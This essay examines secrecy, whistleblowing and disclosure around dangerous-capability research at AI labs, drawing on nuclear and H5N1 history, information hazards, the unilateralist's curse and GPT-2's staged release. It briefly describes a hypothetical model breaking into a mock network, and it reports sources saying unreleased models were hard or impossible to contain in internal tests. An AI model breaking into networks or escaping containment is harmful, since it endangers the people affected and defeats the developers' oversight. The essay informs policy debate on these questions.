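# Secrecy, disclosure and dissent in dangerous capability research at AI labs

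## What labs keep secret, and what an employee with a concern can do

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. They test each model before outsiders can use it, and they never release some models. Until a model is released, almost everyone who knows what it can do works for the company. These employees sometimes learn that a model could cause severe harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. Confidentiality agreements stop them from sharing what they learn freely. Publishing some of it would also do damage, since an account of how to carry out an attack is as useful to attackers as to defenders.

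*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) was signed by thirteen current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They said confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. They also accepted that anyone who reports a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A year later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) still found that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from what developers chose or were required to disclose.

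### The work and what it produces

Dangerous capability research is work that creates, draws out or measures an AI system's ability to cause severe harm. For example, a team might build a mock company network, tell a model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. The purpose is usually protective, but the team has to get the model to attack as competently as it can to measure the ability properly, so good research of this kind produces a more complete demonstration of the danger than existed before.

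A model consists of its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the code that runs them. Someone who copies the weights onto suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, for example before the lab has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluations until recently tended to use the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and was arguing for more access.

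A design document is a written description of a method, architecture or plan, such as a memo on how to arrange the parts of a new model. Someone has to build from it before there is a system that can act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, makes a similar distinction in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), noting that a thief might want the weights themselves or the "algorithmic secrets" for building a rival model. It adds that a trained model can still be stolen after a lab stops using it, as long as the lab stores the weights.

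Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which staff used widely during the later stages of its development. Writers disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limit it to systems available only to their developer. Charnock and colleagues also include models that customers can use, if those models do sensitive work inside the lab, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. The narrower sense matters more for secrecy, because no customer or independent researcher has had the chance to notice anything about such a model.

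### An engineer with a finding

Suppose an engineer named Ruth tests unreleased models at a large AI lab. She runs a recent checkpoint against a mock network, and it breaks in. She fixes the vulnerability it used, and it finds another. The model's release is months away, but colleagues in other departments already use it to write code and have given it access to some of the company's real servers for that work. Ruth thinks internal use should stop until someone fixes the problem, but her manager thinks the existing monitoring is enough.

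Ruth now has several things she could pass on. She knows that the model can break into networks, and she has logs that show how, step by step, including weaknesses in software that real companies run. She has also read a design document on the training method that she suspects produced the skill, and she can open the checkpoint itself. Knowing only that the model can break into networks would help an attacker very little, but an attacker who got the checkpoint would have the whole ability.

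*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a proposal for checking whether parties to a future treaty comply with it, would protect whistleblowers who share high-level descriptions of a possible violation and information for investigators to follow up. The protection would not cover digital transfers of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. The rule is sensible, but a high-level description is hard to check, since an engineer who has misread her own test would send the same description as one who has read it correctly.

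### Two reasons for secrecy

Ruth's employer has a public-safety reason to keep her logs private. They are an information hazard, which means they contain true information that could be dangerous if it spread. Similarly, a security researcher who discovers a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, normally warns them before telling the public. METR draws this comparison for AI capabilities and concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection.

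The other reason is commercial advantage. Charnock and colleagues say that fuller disclosure could show competitors how a lab divides its computing power, and therefore where its research is heading, and could alert them to a training run long before the product appears. They also mention a separate motive, which is that a lab may attract criticism and regulators if it admits its models work with little human oversight. They think labs can deal with most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the detail to regulators and trusted outsiders, but they doubt that anything fully removes the worry about reputation.

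Companies tend to give safety and commercial reasons together when they withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to the company's safety work "could be useful to malicious actors, or is commercially sensitive". Microsoft's safety framework is its written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the framework commits Microsoft to publishing information about a model with care, both to minimise information hazards and to protect commercially sensitive material. Both statements are reasonable, but a reader would need to see the missing text to tell which reason explains a particular gap.

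Sometimes a lab has both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. The training method in Ruth's design document produces a capable model, which would make it worth money to a competitor and dangerous in a criminal's hands. A lab could truthfully cite safety while caring mostly about its lead. Insiders are better placed to judge, which is one argument *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes for whistleblowing. This legal study counts trade secrecy and copyright among the obstacles to disclosure about AI.

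### Dissent, disclosure and leaking

Dissent is objecting to a decision. Ruth dissents when she tells her manager that internal use should stop, and she would also be dissenting if she refused to work on the project. Dissent doesn't require giving anyone new information. Disclosure is passing information on, whether to the company's compliance office or to a regulator, and leaking is disclosure without permission. An employee can leak without dissenting, for instance by selling a design document to a competitor.

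The term "whistleblower" can describe someone who had permission to disclose or someone who did not, because definitions vary. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a 1985 definition by the management scholars Near and Miceli that covers disclosure of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action", which includes a report to the compliance office. Another definition in the same chapter covers only disclosures made outside the normal channels. The Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, uses a broader definition than either. Its list, reproduced in Santa Clara University's *whistle blowing in the public sector*, ranges from telling a supervisor to leaking evidence to the media, and includes refusing to participate.

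An employee who discloses information without permission has not necessarily done wrong, because the company that grants permission may be the party with something to hide. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017), a philosophical article, instead emphasizes the discloser's intent and whether the disclosure is informative and truthful about a matter of public interest.

Permission can also be unclear to the people involved. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three employees over their dealings with an external testing organisation. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reported an unnamed source's claim that they had given the organisation internal information, including design knowledge about how OpenAI's systems were built, but not a model. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it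 had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three replied that their outside contacts fell within their mandate and that they had coordinated them with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Both sides agree that conversations with outsiders took place but dispute whether OpenAI had authorised them, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that would let anyone else decide.

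### The steps open to an insider

Ruth can take her concern through seven steps, from raising it with her own team to resigning. She doesn't have to follow them in order, and she can resign at any point. But Hilton and colleagues accepted that staff should go first to the board, regulators or an independent expert body once there is an adequate anonymous process for reaching them. They reserved the right to go straight to the public if there isn't one.

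An employee with a concern would normally start with her team. Her colleagues have the same access, so she can tell them everything she knows without adding any risk, and they can rerun the test that worried her. Many concerns ought to be resolved at this stage. For example, the team might find that the mock network used in the test had a flaw that no real network would have.

If that fails, she can use an internal channel for raising concerns, such as a more senior manager, a compliance team or an anonymous line. Microsoft's framework, for example, offers staff the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, meaning any adverse treatment for raising a concern. The compliance officer learns that someone is worried and roughly why, but may not be able to judge a technical claim. If only four people ran the test, she may also be easy to identify even if she reports anonymously.

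People do seem to raise concerns internally first. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites a 2021 report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards for tips about financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisations. They were successful tipsters, mostly outside AI, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Ruth's colleagues would do. AIWI also reports, from its own interviews, that a large share of AI insiders did not know of their company's reporting system or did not understand it. AIWI gives no numbers and campaigns on the issue, so this is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

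The next option is the board of directors. Information given to a board committee stays in the company, but directors can overrule the chief executive. They learn from Ruth that a member of the testing staff disagrees with management about a specific danger, and a summary prepared by management might have left out that disagreement. They will probably ask the executives for their side, so the executives will hear of the complaint too.

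A government authority is the first recipient outside the company. Officials learn which lab is involved and what the model did, but the public may learn nothing for a long time. Ruth may not need to send her logs. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 law requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials with such a summary can compare it with her description and ask the lab about any difference.

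An outside evaluator can do more with the technical detail. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's, making them embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with continuing access inside a company). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. Staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Ruth could therefore explain her finding to METR and go through the logs, but she would have to withhold any part of the design document that describes the architecture. The public learns what METR publishes, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

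Other evaluators work under different terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access" and had the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Ruth needs to know which arrangement applies before she says anything to an evaluator.

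An employee who goes to the press usually gives the reporter her name as well as her story, and everyone else, including competitors and hostile governments, can read what the reporter prints. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model is not safe merely because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might accept delays at its own expense. The number of sources is good evidence that the worry is widespread. It is harder to judge from the article whether the worry is justified, because the sources were anonymous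 and readers could not examine the tests. Politicians still reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

If Ruth resigns in protest without giving her reasons, the public learns only that she has left. She also loses her access, so she can no longer rerun the test or find out whether anyone fixed the problem. Her old contract may still restrict what she can say about why she left. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, says that Google DeepMind staff in London found that their contracts contained lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. A Google executive told staff that the company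 would not enforce the clause against former employees, and a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extend it beyond the end of employment. Current staff asked Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well.

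## Secrecy and objection in physics and biology, 1939 to 2016

Physicists and biologists faced versions of Ruth's problem long before AI companies did. Some tried to keep a dangerous finding out of print, and others objected to how their own government planned to use one. Philosophers have since used cases like these to work out when one person should disclose something that colleagues would keep secret.

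### The fission papers, 1939 and 1940

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons. If there are enough of them, they split further nuclei, starting a chain reaction that could be used in a power station or a bomb. At the start of 1939 nobody had published how many neutrons were released, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted the number to stay unpublished. He had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he had suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and found secrecy in science alien.

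In New York, Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also working on fission. He said he might later send a cable proposing that everyone hold back their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

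By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller argued for withholding the result. Fermi disliked this but said he would abide by the majority's wish, and he asked *Physical Review* to delay the papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

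Joliot refused to join the agreement to withhold publication. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes his refusal to a letter that *Physical Review* had published before all the Americans had joined. Weart, drawing on the cables and later interviews, gives several other reasons. A press release had wrongly suggested that Americans were already publishing the key result. Joliot also believed in open science and expected somebody to break the agreement. He needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and he doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands.

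The French then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. He has good evidence that the French paper prompted the official programmes, but German chemists had helped to discover fission, and it's hard to believe that their government would have stayed ignorant for long.

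Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that predicted, in effect, how to make plutonium. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to keep back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, but Fermi's figure would have given the Germans a reason to check their own.

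That June, *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists describing the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved the harmless papers, showed the sensitive ones to a limited circle, and planned to publish the sensitive ones later with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

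Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed a year earlier, but France was now falling to the German army, and the request came from a committee of the scientific establishment. Joliot had thought the earlier request came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The promise to preserve credit probably helped too. Szilard had gone further and suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publishing.

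### Objections inside the Manhattan Project

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, objected to how the government might use the bomb, but they could not take the argument to the public because the bomb's existence was secret.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined to stop Germany from being the only country with a bomb. When it became clear in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, written about forty years later, he says the intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy. Rotblat could show that the reported conversations were invented, though he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief conceded the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Their agreed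 cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's obituary of him in *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race for the bomb. His resignation could not persuade colleagues who never heard the reason for it. Rotblat thought some who stayed were curious whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives or feared for their careers. He believed most had no moral scruples about the work.

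On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck, sent a secret written objection. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that other countries knew the basic science and would have bombs within years whatever America kept secret. It said that only an international agreement could give lasting protection, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach one. The scientists proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations.

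Franck's group also argued that if no agreement was possible, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because America would gain from letting rivals enter the race late and "on the basis of guesswork". Four senior scientists, including Fermi, reviewed the proposal for the Interim Committee and wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Franck's group therefore got a hearing from people who could judge its technical claims, but only after the committee had decided.

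When one of the seven asked to publish the document in 1946, army censors first cut parts of it. Some cuts concerned technical matters, such as the value of thorium as a raw material, but Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that others were purely political. The censors had blotted out one sentence so heavily that he needed the original to read it. It expressed a fear that using the bomb early and unannounced "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany" (he is unsure of the word "nascent").

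Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president. He first petitioned Truman not to use the bomb at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed. He then softened the petition to win more support. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 others asked that America not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

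General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. He then sent it to the Secretary of War's office, where an assistant filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

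Secrecy also limited who could sign the petition. Many workers did not know they were making a bomb, so they had no reason to object. At Oak Ridge, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. The implication was true, so staff could not discuss the objection in writing without revealing secret information.

Groves had meanwhile been looking for evidence against Szilard. He wrote to Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in 1943. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that Szilard had refused to answer a question because he now worked for the American government (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

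The junior signers had less protection. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, describes two later lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them had left the project. He concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible but inferred from the lists themselves. Few signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, but others had moral objections to the work.

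### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. The method was not secret, and most of the people who objected used it themselves. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments.

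The pause held until the following February, when about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Several prominent biologists argued against restrictions, but most participants agreed that work could resume with precautions matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Most also wanted a few experiments to remain off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

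The organisers had an easier task than Szilard. They asked people to delay experiments, and a delayed experiment produces no information that could leak. They could also discuss the danger openly, since they worried more about accidents than about enemies, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. Critics have complained that scientists with a stake in the research decided what risks everyone else would run.

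### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was more like the fission case. H5N1 has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a virus that carried H5N1's surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The information that might be kept secret was the list of mutations and the method for producing them.

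The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers who needed them, but nobody produced a workable one. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year.

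Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. They thought health officials in countries with outbreaks could use the mutations as warning signs. In March the American board examined revised manuscripts and heard new evidence, including a clarification that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board then reversed itself. All the members who voted supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they approved Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result. Fouchier still needed an export licence, which the Dutch government granted, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

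A board member could reasonably have voted for restriction in December and for publication in March. The board had different manuscripts and more information the second time, and nobody had found a way to share the details selectively. The reversal therefore need not be read as an admission that the first decision was wrong.

### What makes information hazardous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides terms for what these scientists were arguing about. Ruth's logs would be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, and he distinguishes six ways such information can be transmitted.

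A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or a blueprint for a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a developer who can fill in the details. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can help an imitator. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many published ideas is the most dangerous, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it.

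The other three are less obvious. A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's way of organising itself. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. For instance, serious academics may avoid an important subject because it attracts cranks. An evocation hazard comes from how something is presented, as when a vivid description of an event has effects that a dry one would not.

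This helps explain why the biosecurity board's first proposal, to remove the mutations from the H5N1 papers, could only have been a partial solution. It would have dealt with the data hazard, but readers would still have learned that such a virus could be made, and months of news coverage had already drawn attention to it. Franck and his colleagues had noticed the same problem with the bomb, since rivals would have learned from a public demonstration that it worked, even without a blueprint.

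Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can backfire, because an adversary may infer that the idea is valuable. Szilard ran that risk in 1939 whenever he asked a physicist to keep quiet.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. If a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, that counts as an information hazard for the firm, even though the public may benefit. So someone who calls a document an information hazard still has to say whom it endangers. Bostrom says he is not trying to settle how likely or serious a harm is, or how it compares with the benefits of publishing.

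### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people hold the same dangerous finding and any of them can publish it. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether publication would do more good than harm. If it would in fact do more harm, the finding will still come out if just one person greatly overestimates the benefit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this tendency the unilateralist's curse. They compare it to an auction in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

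If each of n people independently has a probability p of misjudging a harmful disclosure as good, the chance that nobody discloses is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.05, so that each person is right 95% of the time, the chance of a harmful disclosure with 5 people is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%.

The same calculation applies to the opposite error, withholding a warning that is needed. Suppose a warning goes out only if everyone agrees, and each person recognises the need for it with probability 0.95. The chance that all n people agree is then 0.95^n.

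| People | Harmful disclosure happens when any one person can make it | Needed warning goes out when everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 36% |

With ten careful people, then, letting anyone disclose leads to a harmful disclosure 40% of the time, and requiring unanimity blocks a necessary warning 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat the second problem as a form of the same curse, in which one person can block an action instead of taking it. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

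A chain of command can have the same effect as a veto. Szilard's petition had to pass through Compton, Nichols, Groves and an assistant in Washington. If each of four people forwards a justified warning 95% of the time, only about 81% of justified warnings arrive. The petition's chances were worse because Groves was deliberately obstructing it.

The 5% figure is only an illustration. Bostrom and colleagues derive the error rate from how bad the disclosure would be. In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person mistakes it for a positive one about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. If the true value is much lower, hardly anyone makes the mistake.

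"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that when each member of a group can act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. One way is to demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold is zero for a person deciding alone, 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. People could also defer to an existing institution, or agree that one person decides for all of them. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, although nobody would accept it.

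One objection is that the principle would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than harmful ones. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers released. The second reply is weaker than it looks because the outsiders had not read the papers. Ellsberg would have had to guess how they would vote if they had, and someone who overestimates the value of a leak will probably overestimate its popularity too.

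Their best reply is that other pressures may already hold people back. If employees stay silent because they fear dismissal, a group may disclose too little despite the curse, and more conformity would worsen the problem. The curse is a reason for caution, but whether an institution has too many disclosures or too few depends on what happens to people who speak.

### Majority decisions and shared mistakes

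A majority vote guards against both errors because one unusual judgment no longer decides the matter. If at least six of the same ten people must agree to disclose, a harmful disclosure requires six people to make the same mistake, which happens about once in 360,000 cases. A needed warning fails only if five or more people miss the need for it, which happens about once in 16,000.

Those figures are far too optimistic for real committees because they assume that people make mistakes independently. Colleagues usually read the same reports and have the same training. Suppose that a flawed experiment misleads all ten members in 4% of cases, and that otherwise each member errs independently 1% of the time. Each is still wrong about 5% of the time overall. The chance that at least one wrongly discloses falls from 40% to about 13%, but the chance that a majority wrongly does so rises from almost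 nothing to about 4%. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make voting a much weaker protection against error.

The result of a vote also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong. Virologists who thought the ferret experiments too dangerous never did them, so they had no paper to publish or withhold. A vote among the researchers who did the experiments would have leaned towards publication.

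People also respond to what they expect others to do. Joliot published partly because he thought his rivals would, and he also had his funding to consider. He doesn't fit a model in which everyone acts independently and for the common good. A vote would have helped in 1939 only if the losing side had been willing to accept the result. Fermi was willing, and he delayed his papers although he thought secrecy was wrong. Joliot, who worked in Paris, had never agreed to let a majority in New York decide what he could publish.

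## How AI labs moved from open publication to restriction, 2018 to 2025

In the late 2010s AI researchers shared their work about as freely as Joliot thought physicists should. They put their papers online, usually with the code, and many also uploaded the trained model so that others could check that it worked. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study based on 42 interviews with people in the field, that researchers were sharing a working tool as if it were a record of research. Anyone with an internet connection could download the model and use it for something else.

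### Two organisations decide to publish less

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and at first promised openness. According to the blogger Simon Willison, its mission statement included the aim to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" until OpenAI deleted the line in 2018. In its Charter, a statement of principles from the same year, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was only a forecast, and OpenAI didn't specify which results it would withhold or who would decide. Clark (2018), who ran OpenAI's policy team, included the Charter in his testimony to Congress that April.

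The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make very capable AI safe, went further that November. Under the policy in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI's researchers were trying to clarify basic ideas, such as what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal. They worried that a clearer understanding might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. MIRI compared two mathematical tools, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, while probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning. A safety insight like interval arithmetic should be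 published as widely as possible, but one like probability theory might do harm, and it could take years to tell which kind an insight was.

Secrecy also seemed to help people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took a lot of time, and outsiders rarely found them useful.

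MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from other scientists and show donors that the work deserved money, and others working on the same problems would lose the benefit of its insights. MIRI still predicted that its research would go faster overall. It based this prediction mostly on its own researchers' impressions, and outsiders could not easily check it later without seeing the research. MIRI had no product to protect, so its decision is a good example of researchers choosing secrecy without a commercial motive.

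### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. In 2018 OpenAI's staff found that it could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections. That winter he used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and colleagues who saw the samples became more worried.

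Cameron said OpenAI also wanted to set an example. He expected restraint to be very important within about five years and thought the field had to start changing its habits before then. OpenAI was also in a hurry because a Google team had just mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related model.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, or weights, along with a paper on the model and some of the code. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. In May it began calling this a staged release and published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed on 20 August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, says the gaps between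 releases gave people time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI watched for misuse between its staged releases of GPT-2. It found people discussing the model as a tool for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases. The company conceded in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it could not know about every threat.

OpenAI also gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full version. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more willing to release the full version. However, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their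 own ideology.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the output from the full version of GPT-2, but OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If one text in a hundred were machine-written and a detector misjudged 5% of both human and machine texts, then out of 10,000 texts it would correctly flag 95 written by machines and wrongly flag 495 written by people.

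### The people who copied it

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, took about two months to build Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team did not publish the largest version at first, but when researchers emailed Rowan Zellers, the lead author, he looked up their names on Google and then sent it to them. He thought it was more dangerous to keep such models from people who could design defences than to share them. His own defence was a modified Grover that detected fake articles.

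Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, spent about 200 hours copying GPT-2 and announced in June that he would publish the result unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark of OpenAI called him and explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Then Buck Shlegeris of MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. Shlegeris cared more about later, more dangerous models, and thought the staged release could help make caution normal before labs built them. This convinced Leahy not to publish, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break a useful norm. His copy later turned out to be much worse than the original.

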